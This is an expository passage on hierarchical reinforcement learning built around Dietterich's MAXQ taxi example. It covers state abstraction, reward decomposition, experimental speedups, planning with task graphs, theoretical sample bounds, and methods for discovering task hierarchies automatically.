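State abstraction shrinks the value tables in Kaelbling's landmark problem as well as in the taxi problem. The landmark problem has a 10-by-10 grid in which the goal can be on any square, so a flat learner needs 100 x 100 x 4 = 40,000 values. Dietterich's slides give a total of 6,070 once the task is split into driving to a landmark, travelling between landmarks and driving from the last landmark to the goal. Only the final part needs the goal's exact position. The smaller tables also make learning much faster, since MAXQ without abstraction learned more slowly than flat Q-learning in Dietterich's tests.

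To use these conditions, the designer needs some qualitative knowledge of the task, such as that driving works the same way whoever is in the taxi. They don't need to know where the walls are. Dietterich adds that once a program has learned a model of the one-step transitions and rewards, it could check the conditions against that model.

### Why discounting breaks the funnel

With discounting, the completion value includes the factor $\gamma^N$, so it depends on how many steps the child takes. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a passenger going from Red to Blue, the delivery trip is worth about 3.9 when it begins. If the taxi is already at Red, Get takes one step, so the completion value for Root after Get is about 3.5. It is about 3.1 from the square below Red, and about 1.7 from Blue, where Get takes eight steps. Without discounting, it is 12 from all three squares.

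Root's entries must therefore depend on the taxi's square, as must the entries for Navigate in Get and Put. The taxi task would need 1,208 entries instead of 632. That is still well below 3,000, but Root, which gained most from the funnel, would go from 16 entries to 400. Max Node Irrelevance still works with discounting because it already requires that the ignored variables have no effect on $N$. Dietterich concludes in the preprint that MAXQ is less effective with discounted rewards. The more permissive abstractions of Marthi and colleagues don't solve this problem, since they work only with undiscounted values.

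There is a way round it. If Get always ends in the same state $s'$ for a given passenger and destination, the completion value is a product:

$$C(\text{Root},s,\text{Get}) = E[\gamma^N]\; V(\text{Root},s')$$

The first factor depends on the taxi's square and the passenger's waiting place, which have 100 combinations. The second depends on the waiting place and the destination, which have 16. Storing the factors separately takes 116 numbers instead of 400. *Safe State Abstraction and Reusable Continuing Subtasks in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hengst, 2007) splits the value function with two completion functions, which allows abstraction to be combined with reusable subtasks under discounting. The method also handles tasks that go on forever, and Hengst gives an example in which the best policy never ends one of its subtasks.

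### Exploring without the ignored variables

If the five conditions hold, the smaller tables can represent the value of any abstract policy. Dietterich still has to show that the recursively optimal policy is abstract and that the program will find it.

Fixed tie-breaking handles the first part. Two states with the same $x$ have the same Q values, so any tie between children occurs in both states, and a fixed order breaks it the same way in each. Without a fixed order, a robot equally far from two doors might use the upper door when the lights are on and the lower door when they are off, and the parent task's state abstraction could then no longer leave out the lights.

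For the second part, Dietterich adds to the earlier convergence theorem a requirement that the exploration policy be abstract at all times. One common way to explore is to count how often each child has been tried in each state and favour the least-tried. If the program kept these counts for full states, Navigate(Red) might try north when the passenger wanted Blue and south when they wanted Green. The length of the drive would then depend on the passenger's destination, which Navigate is supposed to ignore. Counting by abstract state avoids this. Boltzmann exploration also qualifies if it uses the abstracted Q values, and so does choosing at random with a small probability.

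When the exploration policy is abstract, the program can observe a full transition, discard the ignored variables, and treat the remainder as a sample from the smaller SMDP. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to the same kind of recursively optimal policy. Dietterich describes this as the first proof that a hierarchical method with state abstraction converges to an optimal policy. Dayan and Hinton's earlier method also ignored parts of the state, but it could hide information the learner needed, so they could not offer this guarantee.

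### The taxi that can run out of fuel

The taxi in Dietterich's original 1998 version has a fuel tank that starts with 5 to 12 units. Each move uses one unit, and the Fillup action works only at a filling station. If the fuel level falls below zero, the episode ends with a reward of −20. With 14 fuel levels and the filling station as a fifth possible destination, there are 25 x 5 x 5 x 14 = 8,750 states. The task graph also has a Refuel subtask, which uses Navigate to reach the filling station and then calls Fillup.

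It seems obvious that Navigate should ignore the fuel level, since Root decides whether to refuel. If the taxi has enough fuel to reach its target, the best route doesn't depend on how much is left over, and if it doesn't have enough, no route will get it there.

But Navigate does not satisfy Max Node Irrelevance, because the reward for a move now depends on the fuel level. Suppose a taxi is two moves from Red. With ten units of fuel, the drive is worth −2. With one unit, the first move empties the tank, and the second takes the fuel level below zero and brings the penalty of −20. If Navigate ignores fuel, both drives update the same entry, which ends up between their two values, depending on how often the taxi runs low on fuel. Keeping the fuel level would solve this, but Navigate would then need 4 x 25 x 5 x 14 = 7,000 completion values instead of 500.

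Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem: the program has to determine which node is responsible for a reward. MAXQ normally records all real reward at the leaf nodes, even when the decision that led to it was made near Root. Dietterich's remedy is for the designer to divide up the reward function in advance:

$$R(s'|s,a) = \sum_i R(i,s'|s,a)$$

Here $R(i,s'|s,a)$ is the part of the reward that node $i$ has to account for. The moves keep their −1, and Root takes the −20. In Dietterich's 1998 paper, the program attaches a marker to each reward to show which completion values should include it. For the fuel penalty, these are Root's values for Get, Put and Refuel, since Root has to compare the three when deciding whether to refuel. Without discounting, the completion function becomes

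$$C(i,s,a) = E\big[R(i,s'|s,a) + V(i,s')\big]$$

This lets Navigate ignore fuel, but Root now needs both the fuel level and the taxi's square, because whether the tank will last depends on the fuel level and the distance to the passenger. Root therefore loses the funnel that reduced its entries for Get to 16.

A small error also remains, because running out of fuel ends the episode in addition to incurring a penalty. A taxi seven moves from Red with two units of fuel stops after its third move, but Navigate's value for the drive is still −7. This makes little difference in practice, since a well-trained taxi avoids such states.

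The remedy also requires that the shortest route use the least fuel. If some roads used more fuel than others, the best route could depend on how much fuel was left. Navigate would then need the fuel level in its state, and reassigning the penalty wouldn't help.

Dietterich expected designers to find it easy to divide the reward in most tasks, and reports that it was straightforward in every problem he had studied. He left open the problem of finding an algorithm to do it automatically. *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions* (Marthi, 2007) offers a partial solution. Given a set of state abstractions and multi-step actions, its method learns a modified reward function. It can also split the reward at each time step, and Marthi finds that a good split often requires modifying the rewards first. The method made learning significantly faster in the experiments. However, it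 divides the reward among units that act at the same time, such as the members of a team, while the fuel problem requires dividing it among nested subtasks, only one of which chooses the next move.

### Abstractions that are learned or only roughly right

Dietterich's conditions allow a variable to be ignored only if it makes no difference. Later researchers asked how much performance is lost by ignoring something that matters slightly. Hengst, in *Variable Resolution Hierarchical RL*, proposes heuristics that go beyond safe abstraction and accept a somewhat worse policy to save time and memory. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* pairs options with a state abstraction and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the combination to preserve near-optimal behaviour in any finite MDP. Under further assumptions, such pairs can be arranged in a hierarchy.

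*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns a near-optimal policy from a given abstraction. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, and it tolerates some inaccuracy in the abstraction. But someone still has to supply the grouping of states, as Dietterich's designer does. The paper also points out that options alone usually leave the state space unchanged, which makes learned skills harder to reuse. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by giving each option its own abstract set of states. An option that uses only local information can work in many settings, much as Navigate works for both Get and Put.

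Other methods build abstraction into the hierarchy as they learn it. *Automatic Discovery and Transfer of MAXQ Hierarchies* proves that, under suitable conditions, the task graphs it discovers have compact value tables that are safe in Dietterich's sense. In *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each layer has its own abstract states, and each option is defined by the change it makes to those states.

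*Discovering Temporal Structure* distinguishes between abstraction in the high-level controller, which makes planning more manageable, and abstraction in the low-level one, which speeds up learning each skill. It gives MAXQ as an example of low-level abstraction, but MAXQ uses both kinds. The low-level description fits Navigate, while the funnel conditions save the most at Root, which is the high-level controller.

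Recent systems sometimes put the coarser view of the state at a different level than MAXQ does. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its two levels on different data instead of specifying which variables each should ignore. The high level trains on a broad mixture of goals, and a goal counts as reached if the state passes the environment's own success test, which ignores differences that don't matter to the task. The low level trains mostly on nearby targets and has to match them in every dimension of the state. Using the looser test at the high level improved all the hierarchical methods in the comparison. In MAXQ's taxi problem, by contrast, the low-level Navigate subtask needs only the taxi's square and the target.

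## How much a task graph speeds up learning

In Dietterich's tests, MAXQ-Q learned about twice as fast as flat Q-learning on a noisy taxi problem, about three times as fast on Kaelbling's 10-by-10 maze and about ten times as fast on Parr's large maze of hallways. These results are from the late 1990s, on problems small enough to store the learned values in a table. Later researchers have tried to work out which part of the prior knowledge produces the gain.

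### Dietterich's three experiments

The taxi experiment uses the version with the fickle passenger, and each move goes astray with probability 0.2. Dietterich compared four learners: flat Q-learning, MAXQ-Q without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q with state abstraction, and MAXQ-Q with both state abstraction and greedy execution. He tuned the starting values, learning rate and exploration schedule separately for each learner, to match his best hand-written policy in as few steps as possible, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

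MAXQ-Q with abstraction reached the best hierarchical policy after about 40,000 steps. Flat Q-learning took about twice as long to reach that level, but went on to reach the global optimum, which the task graph rules out. All the MAXQ-Q learners did better than flat Q-learning at first, because the graph prevents many illegal actions. Without abstraction, MAXQ-Q later fell behind flat Q-learning.

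MAXQ-Q had to explore for much longer without abstraction. Dietterich's learners explored using the Boltzmann formula, with a temperature (the reciprocal of $\beta$) that started at 50. Each time a subtask succeeded, its temperature fell by a fixed factor, and exploration had practically stopped by the time the temperature reached 0.1. At Dietterich's settings, Root's temperature reached 0.1 after about 64 deliveries with abstraction and about 15,500 without.

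With greedy execution, MAXQ-Q also reached the global optimum. Its performance dropped during the switch to greedy execution but recovered quickly, and it still matched the best hierarchical policy sooner than the learner that always ran subtasks to completion.

In Kaelbling's landmark maze, MAXQ-Q with abstraction learned roughly three times as fast as flat Q-learning. Without abstraction, it learned much more slowly than flat Q-learning and never matched Dietterich's hand-written policy. In one of Dietterich's examples, the route through the landmarks takes 18 moves, while the shortest route takes 10. Greedy execution saved about one move per trip on average, and flat Q-learning eventually saved about one move more.

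Deterministic moves helped in this experiment. With noisy moves, the robot may slip out of a region before it reaches the landmark, so the strictly safe abstractions reduce the table only from 12,760 values to 12,361. If the designer assumes that the robot never slips, the table needs only 6,171 values, but these are approximate. Kaelbling's original method made the same assumption in a noisy maze.

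Parr's maze offers almost no opportunity for state abstraction. MAXQ-Q stored 52,043 values there, more than Parr's HAM and more than flat Q-learning, which needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ-Q still learned about ten times as fast as flat Q-learning, so smaller tables can't be the only reason a task graph speeds up learning.

This comparison is less controlled than the other two. Some states acquired such low values early that Boltzmann exploration did not work, so the flat learner chose at random with a shrinking probability, while MAXQ-Q tried every child ten times in each state and then acted greedily. Dietterich also picked MAXQ-Q's starting values by hand to suit the maze. For example, he started the completion values after leaving an intersection at about −40, because the hallway that follows takes up to about 40 steps. Some of the tenfold gain may come from these choices, and Dietterich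 did not know whether MAXQ-Q had reached a recursively optimal policy.

### The value of forbidding actions

Jong and Stone (2008), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of the graph's restrictions. They started from R-MAX, a flat method that learns a model of the environment by counting where each action leads. R-MAX assigns an action the highest possible value in a state until it has tried the action there a set number of times (five in their tests), so its plans lead towards actions it has not yet tried that often.

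Their method, R-MAXQ, uses the same counts and optimism but plans within a task graph. Each subtask uses its children's models to compute its expected reward and the probability of ending in each state, and passes both up to its parent. In MAXQ-Q, a child passes up only its reward, and the parent learns the rest from experience.

Jong and Stone expected R-MAXQ to do no better than R-MAX without state abstraction, since R-MAX already explores systematically. In 100 runs on a taxi with noisy moves, R-MAX did need fewer episodes to find an optimal policy. But R-MAXQ earned much more reward in total, and the number of illegal actions accounts for the difference. R-MAX tries Putdown in 396 states where it is illegal. In R-MAXQ, the taxi can attempt a Putdown only at a landmark with the passenger on board, so it makes this mistake in just 12 states, at three wrong landmarks for each of four destinations.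 R-MAX also tries Pickup in 100 states where the passenger is already in the taxi. With five attempts per state and a penalty of 10 for each, the difference is

$$10 \times (396 - 12 + 100) \times 5 = 24{,}200$$

The task graph delayed some mistakes but did not prevent them. The Get subtask can only drive to landmarks, so R-MAXQ can try an illegal Pickup on any other square only when an episode starts there. R-MAXQ therefore took more episodes to converge.

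Jong and Stone then let Root call all six primitive actions as well as the four drives. The taxi could still use Navigate, but the graph no longer ruled out any actions, and the learning curve became indistinguishable from that of R-MAX. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from the graph's restrictions, and making useful subtasks available was not enough without them.

Adding state abstraction made both R-MAXQ and MAXQ-Q learn much faster, with R-MAXQ still ahead. R-MAX improved less, partly because it is a flat learner and may attempt a Putdown when the passenger is not in the taxi, so its model of Putdown has to include the passenger's location.

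The guarantee for R-MAXQ is weaker than these results suggest. Errors in a child task's model can multiply at each level of the graph, so in the worst case the amount of data R-MAXQ needs grows exponentially with the graph's height. Jong and Stone consider this bound loose and note that it covers every possible hierarchy, including bad ones.

### Adding priors on the environment and on pseudo-rewards

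*Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Cao and Ray, 2012) extends MAXQ to use two kinds of prior knowledge a designer may have besides how a task divides into parts. Both are expressed as probability distributions that the program updates as it learns.

The first prior covers the environment. For each primitive action, the agent keeps a distribution over transition probabilities and rewards. At regular intervals (every 50 steps of a subtask in the taxi problem), it samples one model from this distribution, runs MAXQ-Q on that model in simulation, and uses the resulting values to choose real actions. Early on, the sampled models differ widely, so the agent tries different actions. The models become more alike as evidence accumulates.

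The second prior covers the pseudo-rewards of any subtask that can end in several ways. Whenever a parent task finishes, the program uses the reward that followed each child subtask's ending to update the distribution for that ending, then draws a new pseudo-reward from that distribution.

Cao and Ray tested the first prior on a noisy taxi problem and on a resource-collection task with 8,265 states, in which an agent must deliver three units each of gold and wood. They used either a nearly uniform, uninformed prior or a "good" one taken from the results of earlier learning. With the good prior, Bayesian MAXQ converged almost immediately on both tasks. With the uninformed prior, it still learned faster than ordinary MAXQ in the taxi problem and about as fast in resource collection. They did not test a confident but wrong prior, so the experiments don't show how much one would slow learning.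 The abstract of *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* limits the claim of faster convergence to "sensible priors".

The graph helped more in resource collection than in the taxi problem. In the taxi problem, a flat Bayesian learner with an uninformed prior started out worse than Bayesian MAXQ but soon caught up. Cao and Ray suggest that the graph adds little there because the environment is easy to learn. In resource collection, the flat Bayesian learner failed to converge even with the good prior. That prior described what each action does, but rewards are so rare in this task that the learner could not work out a good plan from it. The graph added the information that a good policy collects something and then deposits it.

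The graph also reduced the amount of computation that Bayesian learning needs:

| Method | Seconds for 500 taxi episodes |
|---|---|
| Flat Q-learning | 1.77 |
| MAXQ | 2.06 |
| Bayesian MAXQ, good prior | 96 |
| Bayesian MAXQ, uninformed prior | 205 |
| R-MAXQ | 229 |
| Flat Bayesian learning, good prior | 3,089 |
| Flat Bayesian learning, uninformed prior | 4,684 |

Part of the gap in computing time between the Bayesian methods comes from Cao and Ray giving the flat learner 1,000 simulated episodes per update and Bayesian MAXQ only 200. The flat learner needed the extra episodes, since its performance fell sharply when they cut the number to 250. The graph adds a little computing time to ordinary Q-learning, which uses no simulation.

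In these tests R-MAXQ learned more slowly than plain MAXQ, the reverse of what Jong and Stone had found. Cao and Ray's taxi slips with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. They suspect that errors in the models of primitive actions spread up the graph, and they also had R-MAXQ update its plans only every ten steps to save time.

Cao and Ray tested the second prior on a hallway maze with 4,320 states and a taxi task in which the taxi may drop the passenger at any landmark. In both, setting all pseudo-rewards to zero led to worse policies than setting them by hand. Bayesian MAXQ learned pseudo-rewards that worked as well as the hand-set ones, and it often learned faster.

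They also tried a simpler update, much like the one Dietterich had sketched, that moves each pseudo-reward towards the reward that follows. It did no better than zero pseudo-rewards in the taxi problem and failed to converge in the maze, because changing a pseudo-reward also changes the problem the subtask has to solve. Drawing pseudo-rewards at random lets the program try several versions of that problem before settling on one. Andre and Russell's ALisp method also found the best hierarchical policies, but more slowly, especially in the maze.

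### Planning with a task graph

A program that already has a model of the environment can use a task graph to plan instead of to learn. *Online Planning for Large Markov Decision Processes with Hierarchical Decomposition* (Bai, Wu and Chen, 2015) does this with MAXQ-OP, which chooses an action for the current state by searching ahead. An ordinary search looks ahead one primitive action at a time and soon runs out of time. MAXQ-OP can assume that driving to Red will end at Red, estimate the total reward for the drive, and continue the search from there.

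This shortcut requires more prior knowledge than learning does. A completion value depends on how the rest of the task will go, so a planner can't compute it before solving the problem. For each subtask, the designer therefore has to supply an estimate of where it is likely to end and a rough formula for the value of states beyond the search depth.

In a taxi task with noisy moves, MAXQ-OP earned an average reward of 3.93 per episode, which was within the margin of error of the optimal 4.01. It took 0.2 milliseconds of computing time per episode. The fastest flat planner in the comparison earned 3.80 and took 41 milliseconds.

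Bai and colleagues also used the method in RoboCup's simulated football league, where each team has 11 players and an agent has a tenth of a second to choose each action. A state consists of 136 continuous variables. If each variable took only 1,000 values, there would be $10^{408}$ states, too many to store in any table. In their graph, Root chooses between Attack and Defense. Attack can call subtasks such as Shoot, Pass and Dribble, which call subtasks for kicking the ball to a chosen point. Their team, WrightEagle, won five world championships and came second five times in ten years.

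That record doesn't show how much the graph contributed, because a team's success depends on many things and Bai and colleagues did not test a version without the graph. In a narrower test, they replayed one attack from the 2011 final 100 times against the team that had come second. WrightEagle scored 28 times when MAXQ-OP chose between Pass and Dribble, 17 times when a hand-written rule chose, and 15 times when the choice was random. A gap as large as the one between 28 and 17 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. All three versions used the same graph, so the test measures the value of planning within it.

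### Better exploration as an explanation

Hierarchical methods that use neural networks don't keep a table entry for every state, so a smaller table can't explain their success. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues looked for other explanations, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to navigate a maze or push a block. Flat learners made almost no progress, while hierarchical ones often succeeded. In the best hierarchical method, an upper level picks a target position every ten steps and a lower level moves the robot toward it.

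They first tested whether the hierarchy makes it easier to learn from a given set of experiences. They trained a flat agent on its own experience mixed with 30% from a hierarchical agent. When the flat agent also learned from the total reward over three steps at a time, it matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. The hierarchical agent's main advantage was therefore that it collected more useful experience.

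They then gave flat agents two ways of exploring that imitate a hierarchy. In one, the agent occasionally switches for several steps to a second policy that heads for random targets. In the other, the agent trains five policies on the same task and switches between them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical one on three of the four tasks. Sticking with one policy for several steps was almost always better than choosing a policy again at every step.

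Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks comes from exploration. Jong, Hester and Stone had earlier identified exploration as a key benefit of options, but it depended on specially designed options and a lot of prior knowledge. Hierarchical designs vary widely, and Nachum and colleagues warn that other designs or tasks may give different results. Their agents had no hand-written task graph, and the lower level saw the full state, so the experiments could not show any gain from state abstraction. They also did not test whether a skill learned for one task helps with another.

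The evidence suggests that MAXQ speeds up learning for more than one reason. In the taxi problem and Kaelbling's maze, MAXQ learned faster than a flat learner when it used state abstraction and more slowly when it didn't. R-MAXQ benefited from having fewer policies to try. The taxi's graph improves exploration by preventing pointless attempts, while the hierarchy in the robot tasks improves it by keeping the robot moving in one direction long enough to reach somewhere new.

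Adding levels to a hierarchy doesn't necessarily help. In tabular experiments, *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that hierarchical agents generally beat flat ones, but the advantage seemed to shrink with each added level. The hierarchical agents' results also often varied more in the first few episodes.

### When hierarchy provably saves experience

In theory, a hierarchy speeds up learning most when parts of a task repeat. Wen and colleagues (2020) analysed this case. According to *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they divide the states into regions and treat two regions as equivalent if they have the same transition probabilities and rewards once their states are matched up. In a building with 50 identical rooms, a program can learn about one room and apply the results to all of them. Their limit on the reward lost during learning depends on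 the size of a region, not of the whole problem. But their algorithm needs "exit profiles", which specify how valuable each way out of a region is, and *Realizable Abstractions* argues that these are unlikely to be known in practice. A designer who sets pseudo-rewards by hand faces the same difficulty.

The right hierarchy can greatly speed up learning in problems built to show its benefit. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a learner with the right hierarchy has to plan at only two moments, $W$ steps apart or slightly more. For a learner without the hierarchy, the expected loss grows at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$. But the paper also gives tasks that seem compatible with a hierarchy, yet where using it loses reward in proportion to the episode's length.

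*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, from July 2026, covers programs that learn both levels at once, as MAXQ-Q does. Suppose a building has $n$ rooms, each with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and an episode consists of $L$ subtasks of $H$ steps each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the paper's upper bounds on the number of episodes needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target value are

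$$\text{flat: } \frac{n\,S A\,L^4 H^4}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \frac{S A\,L^4 H^6}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The hierarchical bound doesn't depend on the number of rooms, but it has an extra factor of $H^2$. If each subtask takes ten steps, it is lower than the flat bound only when there are more than 100 rooms. When the total reward in an episode can't exceed 1, as in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, the extra factor disappears and the hierarchical bound is lower by a factor of $n$. Since these are upper bounds, they don't prove that a flat learner needs that many more episodes.

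The paper's experiments used buildings with 4 to 324 rooms, each 3 by 3. The number of episodes the hierarchical program needed before it could guarantee a good policy grew with the square root of the number of rooms. The number the flat program needed grew much faster, and the program became too slow to run with more than 100 rooms. In the smallest buildings, the flat program could guarantee a good policy sooner, although the hierarchical program found one in fewer episodes.

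The proof requires all subtasks to share the same transition probabilities, as the taxi's four Navigate subtasks do. It also requires any nearly optimal policy for a subtask to end in nearly the same states as the optimal policy, with nearly the same probabilities, and to collect nearly the same real reward. Suppose a subtask has two possible endings, worth 1 and 0.99. A policy that always reaches the second is almost perfect by the subtask's own standard, but it leaves the parent task in a different state. Exit has this problem in the two-room maze when the robot is almost equally far from both doors, but the taxi's Navigate(Red) does not. In every example known to meet the conditions, the optimal policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state, and the paper leaves open whether hierarchy can reliably save experience in any other case.

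## Where task graphs come from

In MAXQ, a person draws the task graph. Dietterich expected this to disappoint some readers, and defended it by comparing MAXQ with belief networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another, with probabilities attached. At first, engineers drew the diagrams and experts estimated the probabilities. Researchers then found ways to learn the probabilities from data, and later the diagrams too. MAXQ is at the middle stage, because the program learns the values but not the graph. Dietterich hoped that later research would automate most of the designer's work.

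A graph that a program learns on one task is still prior knowledge on the next, because it restricts the policies before learning starts. It is less useful on the original task, because the program may have had to solve that task first to learn the graph. Learning a graph also requires knowledge, such as a model of what each action does. A graph proposed by a language model is prior knowledge too, but it comes from human writing in general rather than from a designer who has studied the task.

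### How HI-MAT builds a graph from one trip

Neville Mehta, Soumya Ray, Prasad Tadepalli and Dietterich published a discovery method called HI-MAT in 2008, in *Automatic Discovery and Transfer of MAXQ Hierarchies*. It needs three inputs:

- a known goal, in the form of one or more conditions that must all hold
- a model of each action, in the form of a belief network that specifies which state variables the action depends on and which it changes
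- one trajectory that reaches the goal, which in their experiments came from solving a "source" task with flat Q-learning

The example is a taxi trip with six actions: North, East, Pickup, West, South, Putdown. HI-MAT first links the actions by cause and effect. It draws an arrow from one action to a later one if both check or change the same variable and no action in between does. North and East both change the taxi's square, so an arrow joins them. Pickup works only on the passenger's square, so another arrow runs from East to Pickup. An arrow for the passenger's location runs from Pickup to Putdown, skipping West and South because neither checks or changes that location.

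HI-MAT then works backwards from the goal:

1. Putdown achieves the goal of having the passenger at the destination, and all five earlier actions contribute to it. HI-MAT therefore splits off Putdown and gives the other five actions a new goal, which is to meet Putdown's preconditions: the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is at the destination.
2. Pickup achieves the first of these conditions. Going back from Pickup, HI-MAT adds each action whose arrows all lead to actions already in the group. East and North both qualify, so North, East and Pickup form one subtask.
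3. South achieves the second condition. West joins it, but Pickup does not, because its arrow for the passenger's location leads past South to Putdown. West and South form another subtask.
4. North, East and Pickup split in the same way as the whole trip did, into Pickup and a drive that ends at the passenger's location.
5. HI-MAT stops dividing a group when it contains a single action or when all its actions involve the same variables, as in the two drives.

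For this trip, the procedure gives the following graph (the names are only for readability):

| Subtask | Children | Over when |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Prepare, Putdown | the passenger is at the destination |
| Prepare | Get, Drive to destination | the passenger is in the taxi and the taxi is at the destination |
| Get | Drive to passenger, Pickup | the passenger is in the taxi |
| Drive to passenger | North, South, East, West | the taxi is at the passenger's location |
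| Drive to destination | North, South, East, West | the taxi is at the destination |

The termination predicates come from the action models. The model of Putdown compares the taxi's square with the destination, so the predicate does too, instead of using the fixed square where this trip ended. This makes the destination a parameter, like t in Navigate(t). HI-MAT also adds actions that the trip did not use. The first drive used only North and East, but South and West affect the same variables, so the subtask gets all four moves. For state abstraction, each subtask keeps only the variables that its actions or its termination predicate involve.

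The result is close to Dietterich's graph but leaves the learner slightly more to learn. The graph allows the taxi to drive to the destination before it has the passenger, so the learner has to learn the order of Prepare's children. HI-MAT also doesn't merge different versions of the same subtask, so the learner has to learn the two drives separately.

### What HI-MAT guarantees

If the original trip contains no unnecessary actions, the graph is guaranteed to permit it. Each subtask keeps enough variables to determine its expected reward. If the action models also list no spurious influences, the graph's largest table is no larger than that of any other safe graph that permits the trip. For a trip of $l$ actions, the graph stores at most about $l$ times the minimum number of values. This analysis leaves out funnels, which provide much of the saving at Root in Dietterich's taxi graph.

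These guarantees cover the size of the tables, not the quality of the policy. HI-MAT sets no pseudo-rewards, and its designers acknowledge that hierarchical optimality may require them. A discovered subtask for leaving a room could therefore send the robot through the nearer door even when the other door is better.

### Transfer to a new task

HI-MAT has to solve a source task first, so its benefit depends on reusing the graph. In the taxi test, the source and target tasks differed only in where the walls were. MAXQ learned about as fast with the discovered graph as with a hand-drawn one, and both were much faster than flat Q-learning. Copying the learned values along with the graph made learning slower than copying the graph alone, because the agent had to unlearn its old routes.

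The second test used Wargus, a strategy game in which workers collect gold and wood. The source task had one worker, a 25-by-25 map and a target of 100 units of each resource. The new task had three workers, a 50-by-50 map and a target of 300 units. The discovered graph led to faster learning than the hand-drawn one, even though only the hand-drawn graph shared subtasks between parents. The researchers attribute this to the discovered graph's stricter termination conditions, which left fewer policies to try. HI-MAT could not handle conditions involving numbers, so they replaced the resource amounts with yes-or-no variables for whether the worker had met each target.

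Mehta, Ray and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Discovery and Transfer of Task Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that hierarchies based on cause and effect transfer more robustly than knowledge tied to the details of the source task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) criticises MAXQ because its hierarchy, termination conditions, pseudo-rewards and abstractions come from outside and do not develop over the program's lifetime. HI-MAT removes only part of that limitation, because it builds its graph once and its designers left open how to change it for a task that needs a different structure.

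### HEXQ and VISA

Two earlier methods build a hierarchy without a successful trajectory. HEXQ (Hengst, 2002, *Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ*) ranks the state variables by how often they change and handles the one that changes most at the lowest level. It doesn't need action models either. In the taxi problem, the taxi's location changes on most steps, the passenger's location changes twice per trip and the destination never changes, so HEXQ puts driving at the lowest level. VISA (Jonsson and Barto, 2006, *Causal Graph Based Decomposition of Factored MDPs*) uses action models to work out which variables influence which. For example, a person has to be next to a stereo to turn it on, so VISA creates a subtask for getting there. Such dependencies also explain why HEXQ's ranking tends to work, since a variable that must have the right value before another can change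 usually changes more often.

VISA can create far too many subtasks when variables influence one another. HI-MAT's designers showed this with a puzzle in which seven bits start at 0 and must all become 1. Flipping a bit at the wrong moment resets it and all the bits before it. VISA treats the first six bits as a single unit and creates 16 subtasks, one for each arrangement from which the last bit can change. HI-MAT used a trajectory that set the bits from left to right, so it built a simple chain. VISA learned more slowly than flat Q-learning on this puzzle, but the researchers designed the puzzle to favour HI-MAT.

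All three methods require the designer to describe the state with suitable variables. If the designer numbered the taxi's states from 1 to 500, the state would be a single variable, which none of the methods could divide.

### Inferring which subtasks must come first

An agent may be given the subtasks but not the dependencies between them. Sohn and colleagues address this case in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020). They define a subtask by a completion set (the states in which it is complete), a precondition and a reward for completing it. The preconditions and rewards make up the subtask graph. The agent explores a new task for a few episodes to infer its graph, then uses the graph to earn as much reward as it can.

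At every step, the environment reports which subtasks are complete and which are eligible (their preconditions hold). For each subtask, the program fits a decision tree that predicts eligibility from the list of completed subtasks, then converts the tree into a logical expression. It estimates each subtask's reward by averaging the rewards received for completing that subtask. This is not inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent receives the rewards itself.

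Suppose the task is to make breakfast, and boiling an egg requires both picking up the egg and filling a pot. The agent has seen three situations:

| Egg picked up | Pot filled | Boiling eligible |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes |

The simplest tree that fits is "the pot is full", which is wrong because the egg matters too. Only the missing case, a full pot and no egg, would show this. The agent therefore earns an exploration bonus for reaching new combinations of completed subtasks. The bonus is larger when a subtask that has rarely been eligible is eligible, or when one that has rarely been ineligible is ineligible.

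In the strategy game StarCraft II, the program inferred 163 preconditions from 20 episodes. Its predictions of when a subtask was eligible had an average precision above 94% and an average recall above 96% across every possible combination of completed subtasks. It also learned which buildings it didn't need for training soldiers and stopped constructing them. StarCraft does not reward individual subtasks, so the researchers used the exploration bonus instead.

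An arrow in a precondition graph means that one subtask must be complete before the next can start, whereas an arrow in a MAXQ graph means that one subtask may call another. In a precondition graph for the taxi, the arrows would run from reaching the passenger to Pickup, then to reaching the destination, then to Putdown. In MAXQ's graph, an arrow runs from Get to Pickup because Get may call Pickup, and the termination predicates determine the order. Inferred preconditions could help a designer write those predicates, such as the one that keeps Put from starting before the passenger is in the taxi.

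However, a precondition graph doesn't group subtasks under parents or specify which variables each one can ignore. Sohn and colleagues also assume that the agent has already learned to carry out each subtask and can tell when it is complete. Some methods learn subtasks and rewards together from demonstrations instead.

### Task graphs from language models

A language model can propose subtasks from a task description, without needing action models or a solved example. The proposal may contain errors, and recent systems check for them in different ways.

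*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to write reward machines, which divide a task into stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The model also writes the code that tests whether a stage is over, which serves as a termination predicate. A second model critiques the result, the first revises it, and a person can intervene. A standard learner trained with these rewards solved three difficult key-and-door puzzles on which the comparison methods made no progress. In a game similar to Minecraft, a learner with a generated reward machine consistently progressed from gathering wood to mining a diamond.

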